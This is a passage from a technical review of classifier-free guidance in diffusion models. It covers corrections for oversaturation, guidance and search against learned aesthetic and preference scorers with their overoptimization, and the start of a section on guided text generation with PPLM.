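The simplest correction, static thresholding, clips every value of the estimate to the range from −1 to 1. Saharia and colleagues found it essential at large weights, where the sampler otherwise produced blank images. Even with clipping, the images grew oversaturated and lost detail as the weight rose. In the example, clipping gives (1.0, 1.0), so the two pixels become identical.

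Dynamic thresholding, which Imagen introduced, finds a chosen percentile s of the absolute pixel values. If s is above 1, the sampler clips the estimate to [−s, s] and divides by s. With s = 2, the example becomes (0.5, 1.0), so the two pixels remain distinct. The division also moves pixels that were already in range toward grey, so 0.4 becomes 0.2. This may be why opinions of the method differ. Saharia and colleagues credit it with more photorealistic and detailed images, whereas Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, write that the images it produces tend to lack detail.

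Dynamic thresholding needs a known range of values, which latents do not have. According to *Characteristic Guidance* (2023), it corrects colour casts well in pixel space but not in latent space, and it does little to correct errors in an image's content.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, proposed a correction that works in both pixel and latent space. They developed it after fixing a fault in Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, which leaves 6.8 per cent of the image's amplitude at the last step. The network learns to infer the image's average brightness from this remnant. Sampling starts from pure noise, whose average is zero, so the model always produced pictures of medium brightness. Changing the schedule to end in pure noise let the model make very dark and very bright pictures, but guidance then overexposed them easily.

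Their remedy compares the standard deviation of the network's conditional output with that of the guided output:

rescaled = guided · (standard deviation of conditional / standard deviation of guided)

final = φ · rescaled + (1 − φ) · guided

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.1 for the conditional pair and 0.5 for the guided one, so full rescaling multiplies the guided pair by 0.2 and gives (0.2, 0.4). Lin and colleagues found fully rescaled images "overly plain" and chose φ = 0.7 by eye at γ = 7.5. In the example, φ = 0.7 gives (0.44, 0.88). Their FID improved from 22.96 to 21.66, but that comparison included the new noise schedule and two other changes, so it does not measure the effect of rescaling alone.

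### Removing the part that only adds contrast

Rescaling shrinks the whole estimate, including whatever guidance has improved. Adaptive projected guidance (APG), the method of Sadat and colleagues, instead splits the difference between the two estimates. One part is parallel to the conditional estimate and the other is orthogonal, or at right angles, to it. If c is the conditional estimate and d the difference,

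parallel part = (d · c / c · c) · c

For c = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (0.1, 0.3), d · c is 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30 and c · c is 1. The parallel part is (0.18, 0.24), and the orthogonal part is the remainder, (−0.08, 0.06). At γ = 5, adding four times the parallel part multiplies the conditional estimate by 2.2, much like turning up a contrast control. Adding four times the orthogonal part alone gives (0.28, 1.04), which is close to the legal range. The difference between the pixels is then 0.76, compared with 0.2 before guidance.

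APG multiplies the parallel part by a factor η, with a recommended value of 0. It also shortens d whenever its length exceeds a radius r, and it subtracts a fraction of earlier differences, which Sadat and colleagues call reverse momentum. They advise setting r near the average length of d and the fraction between 0.25 and 0.75. The projection must use the denoised estimate, because when they projected onto the predicted noise instead, the images barely differed from those of plain guidance.

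Saturation in the next table is the average of the saturation channel after conversion to hue, saturation and value.

| Model | γ | FID, plain | FID, APG | Recall, plain | Recall, APG | Saturation, plain | Saturation, APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 10.42 | 6.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 8.65 | 4.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 19.14 | 9.34 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
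| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 27.53 | 22.21 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 26.29 | 25.35 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Precision changed by at most 0.03, and the images matched their class or prompt about as well as before. The weights are high for these models. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that EDM2-S did best at γ = 1.4 when guided throughout sampling. The table shows that APG repairs much of the damage at γ = 4, but that does not make 4 a good choice.

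In the ablations, the projection matters less than the explanation suggests. On EDM2-S, APG lowered saturation from 0.46 to 0.37 without the projection and to 0.33 with it. The limit on length improved FID the most. Removing it raised FID to 7.93, compared with 6.63 without the projection.

*CACFG* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested APG on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL over a range of weights. APG had the lowest saturation throughout, but the competing method scored better on NIQE and BRISQUE, which rate an image without a reference photograph.

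### Too much low-frequency guidance

Heavy blurring removes the high-frequency part of an image, which holds edges and texture, and leaves the low-frequency part, such as broad areas of colour and shading. Song and Lai removed the high-frequency part from both predictions before applying guidance. The images lost fine detail but were still oversaturated, so low frequencies alone are enough to cause oversaturation.

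Song and Lai argue that the problem arises where the low-frequency signal changes little between steps, because pushes in the same direction add up there, while fluctuating pushes partly cancel. Their example is a pixel that starts at 0.5 and moves by γ × 0.1 at every step. Taken literally, that pixel would reach 2.5 after their 20 steps even at γ = 1, so the example can show only the direction of the effect.

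Their correction, LF-CFG, halves the low-frequency signal in the guidance difference wherever its change since the last step is less than one standard deviation above the mean. They say this covers two thirds of all locations, but under the normal distribution they assume, it covers 84 per cent. The method therefore weakens low-frequency guidance almost everywhere. When they lowered the threshold to one standard deviation below the mean, which selects the areas they blame for the problem, saturation on Stable Diffusion 3 at γ = 10 was 0.44, the same as for plain guidance. The usual threshold gave 0.37. The threshold also sets the factor that multiplies the signal, so this test changes two things at once, but it suggests a simpler cause, that low-frequency guidance is too strong overall. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) reaches that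 conclusion and uses a low weight for low frequencies and a higher one for high frequencies.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 at γ = 15, FID was 45.4 with plain guidance, 34.6 with APG and 33.9 with LF-CFG, and saturation was 0.48, 0.47 and 0.44 respectively. At γ = 5, however, plain guidance had the best FID of the three on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, so a correction can worsen FID at a moderate weight. These figures are comparable only with each other, because FIDs for the same model and weight differ widely between papers. For plain guidance on Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15, Song and Lai report an FID of 112.7, while Sadat and colleagues report 26.3.

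### Rotating instead of extrapolating

In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin and colleagues found that latents grow longer as the weight rises, and they attribute the colour distortion to this growth. They object that APG only slows it. In the two-pixel example, the projected estimate at γ = 15 is (−0.52, 1.64), which has length 1.72, while the conditional estimate has length 1. APG's radius limits the difference before the sampler multiplies it by γ − 1, so the product still grows with the weight.

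Their method measures the angle between the two estimates and rotates the conditional one further from the unconditional one by γ − 1 times that angle, up to 60 degrees. In the example the angle is 8.1 degrees, so at γ = 5 the rotation is 32.5 degrees. The result is (0.13, 1.05), which has a length of 1.06, compared with 2.24 under plain guidance. The rotation is approximate, but Jin and colleagues prove that the result is never longer than √2 times the length of the conditional estimate.

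Some of the method's stability at high weights comes from its maximum angle, which caps the guidance. In the example, the turn reaches this maximum of 60 degrees at γ = 8.4, and a higher weight has no further effect at that step. Removing the maximum lowered ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 at γ = 8 from 0.97 to −0.78.

### CFG++ and the data manifold

In *CFG++*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain the damage geometrically. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A point between the conditional and unconditional estimates should lie close to that surface, but guidance above γ = 1 extrapolates past both. DDIM then adds a second error by combining the guided estimate with the guided noise prediction to make the next noisy sample.

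CFG++ uses a weight κ between 0 and 1, so the denoised estimate stays between the conditional and unconditional estimates. It then adds noise back using the unconditional prediction. Chung and colleagues show that this removes the early jumps in colour. The sampler also runs more accurately in reverse, which helps when editing an existing picture.

Jin and colleagues point out that CFG++ is equivalent to ordinary guidance with a changing weight. Substituting both versions into the DDIM step gives

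γ = κ / (1 − σ_next / σ_now)

where σ_now and σ_next are the noise levels before and after the step. With 50 evenly spaced steps on Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, κ = 1 corresponds to γ of about 9 at the start, 16 halfway through and 7.5 when a tenth of the steps remain. This agrees with Chung and colleagues' remark that κ = 1 acts much like γ = 12.5 at 50 steps. CFG++ is thus another peaked schedule, and its weaker early guidance could account for the smoother colours. The manifold argument loses force, because the same samples also result from a rule that extrapolates.

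The formula also shows that a value of κ chosen for one step count does not have the same effect at another. Doubling the number of steps cuts the drop in noise level at each step by about half, so γ roughly doubles. Jin and colleagues saw the same tendency in their images, where κ = 0.2 gave fairly normal colours with 10 steps and oversaturated ones with 40.

### Comparing the explanations

Jin and colleagues ran four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 10,000 captions and 10 network evaluations. For CFG++ they set κ to γ/12.5.

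| Method | ImageReward, γ = 4 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 | FID, γ = 4 | γ = 10 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 0.84 | −0.14 | −0.66 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| CFG++ | −0.15 | −1.51 | −1.68 | 18.0 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| APG | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| Rotation | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 16.8 |

At high weights, rotation has the best ImageReward and APG the best FID. Their gains are smaller when compared with plain guidance at its best weights, where it reached an ImageReward of 0.84 and an FID of 16.6. The CFG++ row is hard to interpret. For ten evenly spaced steps on this model, the formula gives a γ of at most three times κ, so the nominal weight of 10 amounts to no more than 2.4. Plain guidance works well at that strength, so the poor scores may come from how CFG++ was adapted to this model.

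The explanations based on length and on low frequencies overlap. At high noise the denoised estimate is blurry, so an update parallel to it is also low-frequency, and it makes the estimate longer. The explanations differ on an update that turns a large blue area orange without changing the estimate's length. That update should be harmless if length is the cause, but could oversaturate the picture if low frequencies are. Extra fine texture lengthens the estimate without changing the broad colours, so it should do harm only if length is the cause. If only the parallel part of an update did harm, orthogonal updates would be safe at any weight.

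The comparison above does not settle whether the length explanation is correct. At γ = 15, ImageReward falls for APG but holds steady for rotation, as that explanation predicts. However, APG's FID keeps improving, and Jin and colleagues measured saturation only for plain guidance. Song and Lai measured saturation but did not test rotation. A decisive experiment would vary length and low-frequency guidance separately on one model and measure saturation each time.

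### Lost variety and wrong scores

Correcting colour does not restore all the variety lost at high weights. APG raised recall considerably on the ImageNet models but only from 0.49 to 0.50 on Stable Diffusion XL. With LF-CFG on SiT, another ImageNet model, recall still fell from 0.72 at γ = 3 to 0.60 at γ = 10. Correcting a sample's colours does not change the pose or layout that strong early guidance gave it. Combining methods helps somewhat. On EDM2-S at γ = 4, FID was 7.49 with a limited interval alone, 6.49 with APG alone and 5.29 with both, and recall with both was 0.65.

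These corrections also do not test whether the guidance signal is right. An adversarial pattern from an external scorer can be a faint, fine texture that keeps every pixel in range and barely changes the length of the estimate. Thresholding, projection and a low-frequency correction would leave it almost intact. With a correction in place, garish colour is no longer an early sign that the weight is too high, so anyone who then raises the weight has to rely more on held-out scorers and on comparing samples across seeds.

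## Guiding toward learned aesthetic and preference scores

Colour corrections don't fix a scorer that gives high scores to the wrong images, a problem that is most likely when the score is meant to measure taste. People who generate pictures often want an attractive one, or the one most viewers would pick, and no class label expresses either preference. Researchers have therefore trained networks to predict human ratings and choices, and guidance can use their output as it uses a classifier's log-probability.

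### How the scorers learn

The aesthetic predictor is the simplest of these networks. Wallace and colleagues describe it as a single linear layer on top of CLIP's image features, fitted to picture ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. It does not receive the prompt, so an attractive picture of the wrong animal can score as well as one of the right animal.

ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) models take an image and its prompt as input. They start from a network that already relates images to text, such as CLIP, and are trained on people's choices between images for the same prompt. ImageReward was trained on rankings by annotators who compared several images per prompt. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices by web application users who wrote their own prompts. The first HPS model used choices by members of a Stable Diffusion chat server, and HPSv2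 used a larger set from hired annotators. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a vision-language model.

A typical training loss, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRM*, use for a scorer of their own, compares the ratings of the chosen and the rejected image:

loss = log(1 + exp(s_rejected − s_chosen))

Under this loss, exp(s_A − s_B) estimates the odds that people prefer image A to image B. A 1-point lead for A corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that A is preferred, and a 5-point lead to 99.3 per cent. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart and sets no upper limit on them.

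When the scorer weight λ is 1, the tilted distribution multiplies the relative probability of two images by the odds that people prefer one to the other. When λ is 10, it uses the tenth power of those odds, so a mild preference of 2 to 1 becomes a factor of 1,024.

Zhang and colleagues compared the scorers with human choices on four test sets, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Scorer | HPSv2 test set | HPSv3 test set | ImageReward test set | PickScore test set |
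|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 65.1% | 48.6% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 76.8% | 59.9% | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | 65.1% | 61.1% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 70.5% |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| HPSv3, larger version | 85.4% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 72.8% |

ImageReward ranks about a third of the pairs in its own test set differently from human raters. On the HPSv2 pairs, the aesthetic predictor is more accurate than ImageReward even though it doesn't use the prompt, so people's choices there depended in large part on qualities visible in the image alone. A scorer can therefore reach good accuracy on such data while giving little weight to whether the image fits the prompt.

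Zhang and colleagues suspect a further weakness in scorers built on CLIP-style encoders. These encoders were trained to match images with captions, a task that depends more on what an image contains than on how well it is made. A scorer built on one may therefore fail to penalize a badly formed hand.

### Do they favour saturated images?

The evidence suggests that learned aesthetic and preference scores partly reward the effects of strong guidance. *Guidance Matters* found that several common preference scorers give higher scores to images made with high guidance weights. Wallace and colleagues found that people liked images hardly more when the aesthetic predictor's gradient was followed through the whole sampler than when a crude one-step estimate was used. They suspect that the predictor rewards vivid colour and contrast. That would explain the result, since even a blurry estimate conveys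 both.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) optimized images more strongly, using an existing method to raise scores from the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 in turn. The images drifted toward oversaturation and lost detail.

ImageReward does react to gross damage, however. In the tests of the rotation method, it fell below zero when plain guidance used high weights.

None of these results isolates colour from everything else that changes with the weight. Anyone choosing a scorer can easily test colour alone by taking a few dozen ordinary images, raising only their saturation in small steps, and recording the rating at each step. If the rating keeps rising after the images start to look garish, guidance with that scorer will push samples toward garish colour too.

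### Following the gradient at each step

The direct extension of classifier guidance adds λ times the gradient of the rating to the model's prediction at every step. Only that prediction keeps the sample close to the prior, so a large λ outweighs it. The scorer usually rates a single denoised guess, which makes the guidance too strong even when the rating is right. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* that the error of this approximation grows in proportion to λ.

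They also ran one of the clearest tests for overoptimization. They used ImageReward to guide two versions of Stable Diffusion at γ = 7.5, then evaluated the images with CLIP, HPS and GenEval, none of which was used for guidance. GenEval checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear. The table includes Universal Guidance, a variant called DATE, and their own lookahead method, LiDAR.

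| Model | Method | ImageReward | CLIP | HPS | GenEval | Seconds for four images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No scorer | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.426 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Universal Guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.355 | 58 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.267 | 0.438 | 33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.478 | 13 |
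| Stable Diffusion XL | No scorer | 0.722 | 0.282 | 0.292 | 0.545 | 42 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Universal Guidance | 0.749 | 0.279 | 0.287 | 0.541 | 334 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | DATE | 0.960 | 0.283 | 0.294 | 0.570 | 272 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | LiDAR | 0.994 | 0.285 | 0.300 | 0.585 | 98 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Universal Guidance raised the guiding score, but scores on all three checks fell, with GenEval dropping by a sixth. Larger values of λ made the images look unnatural. On Stable Diffusion XL, the same method had little effect, good or bad.

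DATE also follows gradients, but it adjusts the encoding of the prompt as well as the noisy sample, and its held-out scores rose slightly in most cases. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) offers a possible reason. Pixels and latents have many dimensions and no built-in structure, so an optimizer can raise the score with noise-like changes that carry no meaning. Changing a text encoding is more likely to alter the picture's content.

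Gradient guidance can also be too weak to raise the target score much. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, tried three other gradient methods with the aesthetic predictor and PickScore. The methods largely preserved variety and held-out scores but barely raised the target score. Results depend heavily on how carefully λ is tuned, because too weak a push has little effect and too strong a push exploits the scorer.

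Choosing among unguided images is a strong alternative to both. In the 58 seconds that Universal Guidance takes to make four images, the unguided model makes 33, enough to choose four images, each the best of eight. According to Kim, Shin and colleagues, the best of eight has an average ImageReward of 0.948, almost three times what Universal Guidance reached. Choosing the best of n also limits how far the samples can depart from the prior, because the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8.

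### Optimizing the starting noise

A sampler turns a particular draw of noise z into a particular image M(z). One can therefore leave the sampler alone and look for better noise:

maximize r(M(z)), starting from a random z

In each round, a finished image is scored and the gradient is backpropagated through the sampler to the starting noise z. Every result is an output of the unmodified model, but this is a weak guarantee, because the model can produce very unusual images from noise that is very unlikely to be sampled.

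A one-dimensional example shows how the search loses variety. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the rating is −(x − a)². A sampler without fresh noise then returns z unchanged, and each gradient ascent step of size 0.05 reduces the distance to a by a tenth. After ten steps, the mean is 0.65a and the variance is 0.12. The tilted distribution with the same mean has almost three times that variance, 0.35. After 50 steps, practically every sample is at a. The number of steps acts as a weight, and the search has no built-in stopping point.

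Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, prove that this drift occurs more generally. If the rating changes smoothly with the noise and the steps are small enough, every step raises the average rating until the gradient vanishes. In their test on a ring of points, the samples gathered at local peaks of the rating.

DOODL, a 2023 method by Wallace and colleagues, constrains the search by rescaling the noise to its original length after every step. It also limits the size of each change, adds a little random noise, and averages the rating over 16 crops of the image. The rescaling matters because random noise in many dimensions has a nearly fixed length. For a Stable Diffusion latent with 16,384 numbers, the length is about 128, give or take 0.7.

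A latent can still have the right length without resembling random noise. For example, a latent in which all 16,384 numbers equal 1 also has length 128, but random sampling would practically never produce it.

In 128 comparisons from DOODL's own tests, people preferred the image optimized for the aesthetic predictor 58 per cent of the time and the original 31 per cent, with the rest tied. They preferred DOODL to ordinary one-step guidance by 48 per cent to 45. Wallace and colleagues add that DOODL was more likely to warp the content, which viewers dislike.

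They also used one CLIP model to guide images for difficult prompts and another, trained differently, to score the results. These scores were about 3 per cent higher than under one-step guidance, and people judged more of the images to match the prompt. In this test, at the guidance strength they chose, the method therefore did improve how well images matched their prompts.

Tang and colleagues' method, DNO, optimizes the fresh noise at every step as well as the starting noise, so it can adjust far more numbers to raise the score. They saw images that scored high but no longer resembled anything the model normally produces, so they added a penalty on noise that would be unlikely as a random draw.

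Zhai and colleagues tested whether such a penalty is enough by running DNO for 50 rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For a prompt asking for a fly, the image reached a high aesthetic score but showed no fly. When the score measured only darkness, DNO produced almost black pictures without the requested white cat.

Their explanation is that similar noise need not produce similar images, so a limit on the noise cannot control what comes out. MIRA, their alternative, penalizes a change in the image distribution instead. It compares the squared length of the model's score along the new sampling path with that along the original one:

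penalty = β · (sum of squared scores, original noise − sum of squared scores, new noise)

Each term in the sums also includes a factor for the noise variance. Zhai and colleagues derive the expression as an upper bound on a KL divergence. But the expression can become negative, although a KL divergence never can, and longer score vectors on the new path lower it. The penalty therefore discourages drift in one direction and may reward it in the other.

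MIRA nevertheless worked well in practice. When both methods optimized the aesthetic score, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3 per cent of comparisons. MIRA's images were also closer to a set of 900 ordinary images, with a CMMD distance of 0.063 compared with 0.281 for DNO, though their aesthetic scores were lower. On Stable Diffusion XL with HPSv2 as the scorer, the preference for MIRA over DNO fell to 55.75 per cent.

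MIRA and DNO both ran for 50 rounds, so it is unclear how much of MIRA's advantage came from a better penalty and how much from milder optimization. Stopping DNO when it reached MIRA's score would help separate the two.

ReNO, which Eyring, Karthik and colleagues proposed in 2024, searches for better noise in models that generate an image in one step, so each round of the search takes much less computation. It also keeps the noise close to what a random draw would give. Zhai and colleagues compared ReNO with MIRA on the fast model SDXL-Turbo, using HPSv2 as the scorer, and people preferred MIRA 63.35 per cent of the time.

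### Reweighting many parallel samples

A third approach generates several samples side by side and repeatedly replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. Statisticians call this sequential Monte Carlo and the samples particles. Kim, Kim and Park combine it with gradients in a method called DAS:

1. Start N particles from random noise.
2. Move each particle by one guided step.
3. Compute a weight for each particle.
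4. Draw N new particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that some appear several times and others disappear.
5. Repeat until no noise remains.

The weight in the third step is

(probability of the step under the prior / probability under guidance) · exp(τ′λ r(x̂₀′) − τλ r(x̂₀))

where the primes mark values after the step. The factor τ, called tempering, rises from 0 to 1, so the ratings count for little while the denoised estimates are blurry. In one of their schedules τ is 0.08 after 10 steps, 0.43 after 45 and 1 after 90.

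The first factor keeps the samples close to the prior. Suppose τ has reached 1 and guidance shifts a particle by 1.5 standard deviations of the fresh noise. At the centre of the shifted distribution, the ratio of probabilities is 0.32. If the rating improves by the full amount predicted from the gradient, the exponential is 9.5 and the weight is 3.1. If it improves by less than half that amount, the weight falls below 1 and the particle tends to disappear.

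The result approaches the tilted distribution as the number of particles, N, grows. This isn't guaranteed with few particles, and tempering then makes a large difference. When Kim, Kim and Park targeted the aesthetic score without tempering, ImageReward stayed low even with 32 particles. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough to reach high values on both scores. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS matched or exceeded the target scores of most fine-tuned models while keeping held-out scores and variety close to those of milder guidance.

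This protects against errors in sampling but not errors in the rating. Copying also reduces variety within a batch. Suppose four particles always have equal weights and the sampler draws each replacement independently. Any two particles then have a 1/4 chance of sharing a parent in each round of resampling. After ten rounds, the chance that they descend from different ancestors is 0.75¹⁰, or under 6 per cent. Kim, Shin and colleagues found that a method of this kind returned four nearly identical images when asked for four.

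This can be consistent with the good variety that Kim, Kim and Park report, because separate runs can differ even when the particles within a run do not. *VASR* (2026) reduces the loss with systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly, so that four equally weighted particles all survive. In tests that included Stable Diffusion, it preserved more separate lines of descent than earlier methods.

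### When fine-tuning changes the prior

Guidance doesn't change the model's weights, so setting λ to zero restores the original samples. Fine-tuning on the same scorers does change the weights, and therefore the model's prior. DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats denoising as a series of decisions and uses reinforcement learning to raise the final image's score. AlignProp instead backpropagates the score's gradient through the sampler to update the weights.

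In the comparisons by Kim, Kim and Park, both methods reached high target scores but did poorly on held-out scorers and on variety. The crocodile images these methods generated resembled one another in colour, background and appearance, and differed greatly from the original model's. A KL penalty during training did not prevent this.

The direction of the KL divergence helps explain the failure. Fine-tuning with such a penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ tilted distribution), which is an average over the images the model already makes. Suppose the tilted distribution has two equally large groups of images and the model has settled in one of them. The divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. The optimal solution includes both groups, but none of the model's samples come from the missing one, so training does little to move the model toward it.

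*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang and others, 2024) proposed TDPO as a remedy. TDPO rewards intermediate denoising steps as well as the final image, and one version periodically resets part of the network that estimates those rewards. Kim, Kim and Park found that TDPO still overoptimized the aesthetic score and raised PickScore too little. They ran it only as a baseline, so their result may understate what its designers could achieve.

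In one of their experiments, which reports exact figures, each method could query the aesthetic predictor only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute for it from the resulting scores. SEIKO fine-tunes the model using that substitute, while DAS reweights samples from the original model. UCB and Bootstrap are two ways to account for the substitute's uncertainty.

| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Perceptual variety |
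|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning, Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| Reweighting, UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| Reweighting, Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

With UCB, the fine-tuned model scores 0.11 higher than the other approach on aesthetics but 1.56 lower on ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account. Someone who compared only the aesthetic scores would choose the fine-tuned model.

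*Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) reports that removing one of its restraints on the predicted rating made training faster but reduced variety and moved the model further from its prior. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches by first searching for varied, highly rated samples and then training the model on them, so that the model learns from groups of samples it might never have produced without the search.

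### Two scoring methods from 2026

The scorer in *DRM* (May 2026) is built from a diffusion model and can rate noisy intermediate samples. Zhang and colleagues removed the last three layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's network and added a small part that outputs a rating. They trained it on 1.4 million human comparisons, adding a random amount of noise to both images. On the HPSv3 test set, its ratings matched human preferences for 74.0 per cent of clean pairs, 73.0 per cent of pairs noised to step 500 and 65.1 per cent of pairs noised to step 750. At the same resolution, the pretrained network reached 71.9 per cent on clean pairs after one pass through the data, while a network with the same design but random starting weights reached 63.0 per cent after three passes.

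For guidance, they generate k candidates at each step and keep the one that DRM rates highest. No gradient of the scorer is necessary.

| Candidates per step | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Perceptual variety | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 | 0.650 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 16.84 | 9.02 | 0.661 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 16.81 | 9.32 | 0.663 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 16.93 | 9.49 | 0.662 | 9.8 |

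Three other scores rose and variety did not fall, which counts against severe overoptimization at this strength. This evidence is weaker than it looks because DRM was trained on the datasets behind HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward, so it may share their mistakes. The experiment also stops at six candidates, before any score clearly begins to fall.

Each candidate is a step that the original model could have taken, but repeated selection can still move samples far from that model's distribution. Choosing the best of six candidates adds at most 0.96 to the KL divergence per step, or about 48 over 50 steps, compared with at most 1.2 for choosing the best of eight finished images. The actual shift may be much smaller. A test with larger k and human judges would show where the benefit ends.

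The lookahead method of Kim, Shin and colleagues, from February 2026, also avoids the scorer's gradient. LiDAR first makes about 50 rough images for the prompt, using only a few sampling steps for each, and rates them. It then generates the real image with a push toward the better ones:

push = sum over rough images of (w*ᵢ − wᵢ) · xᵢ / σ²

Here wᵢ measures how well rough image xᵢ fits the current noisy sample relative to the other rough images, and w*ᵢ is wᵢ multiplied by exp(λrᵢ) and rescaled. An image with a high rating gets a positive coefficient and pulls the sample toward it, while one with a low rating pushes the sample away.

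Kim, Shin and colleagues set λ to 5,000, so a difference of 0.01 in rating multiplies the weight by e⁵⁰. At high noise, the top-rated rough image therefore receives nearly all of w*. The method resembles choosing the best of 50 rough images and then generating a better version of it. The scorer affects only which of those images is chosen and cannot add new patterns, which probably explains why such an extreme λ does so little harm.

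Unlike DRM, LiDAR was compared directly with a method that was overoptimizing. LiDAR's CLIP, HPS and GenEval scores rose along with its ImageReward, and all four kept improving as λ increased. Among the rough images, those with a high ImageReward also tended to score well on the other measures, and LiDAR stays close enough to these images to benefit from that correlation. Kim, Shin and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss of variety. Their evidence consists of automatic scores and example pictures, so it is unclear whether people would agree with the scores.

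### Choosing scorers and limiting them

Combining scorers helps most when one supplies what the other lacks. Kim, Kim and Park guided images with

w · aesthetic score + (1 − w) · 20 · CLIP score

where the factor of 20 brings the two scores to a similar size. For a street scene with classic cars, people and a dog, the dog appeared consistently once w was below 0.9. The aesthetic predictor never sees the word "dog", so even a small contribution from CLIP adds information.

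When the main scorer already reads the prompt, a second scorer may add little. In LiDAR, replacing 10 per cent of ImageReward with CLIP raised the ImageReward score from 0.384 to 0.392, but the held-out HPS score fell from 0.276 to 0.268 and GenEval from 0.478 to 0.473.

GenEval is a good held-out check on a preference scorer because it tests for particular objects instead of predicting taste. HPSv3 is a poor check on DRM, which was trained partly on the same data. The general test protocol otherwise applies unchanged. Even the same scorer can need a different λ if its scores are scaled differently. PickScore values are about 0.22 to 0.26 in one of these papers and about 17 in another.

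Capping the rating limits how much an overrated image can gain. The sampler replaces the rating r with min(r, c), so scores above c bring no further advantage and the gradient there is zero. DOODL similarly minimizes the distance between the aesthetic score and a target of 10, which few images approach. A more useful cap is a rating that the unguided model occasionally reaches. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best of 64 unguided images has an average ImageReward of 1.35.

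With ratings capped at c = 1.35 and typical good images rated 0, the break-even condition from the tilted distribution shows that a bad region a billion times rarer can take over only when λ reaches 20.7 / 1.35, or about 15. Without a cap, it took over at about 4 in the earlier example.

Samples can degrade even when the score stays below a cap. When Universal Guidance lost a sixth of its GenEval score, its ImageReward was only 0.326, less than the 0.414 from choosing the better of two unguided images. Any reasonable cap would have allowed those images, and the degradation was visible only in the held-out measures.

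## Guiding text generation without degenerate text

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampler draws a token from this distribution and adds it to the text. Guidance changes the probabilities to favour a requested attribute, such as a topic or a positive tone. An ordinary text sampler never replaces a token it has drawn, whereas an image sampler can still correct an early mistake while noise remains. When the guidance weight is too high, the text often ends up repeating a single word.

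Two families of methods appeared between 2019 and 2021. PPLM changes the language model's hidden states along the gradient of an attribute discriminator. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts instead reweight the model's output probabilities.

### Changing the hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, applied PPLM to a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. For every earlier token, such a model stores numbers called keys and values, and its later predictions depend on the earlier text only through them. PPLM shifts this stored history H by an amount ΔH before the sampler draws the next token:

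ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^s

Here g is the gradient of log p(attribute | H + ΔH), α is the step size, and the exponent s controls how strongly the rule normalizes the gradient's length. After 3 to 10 such updates, the model computes new token probabilities from the shifted history.

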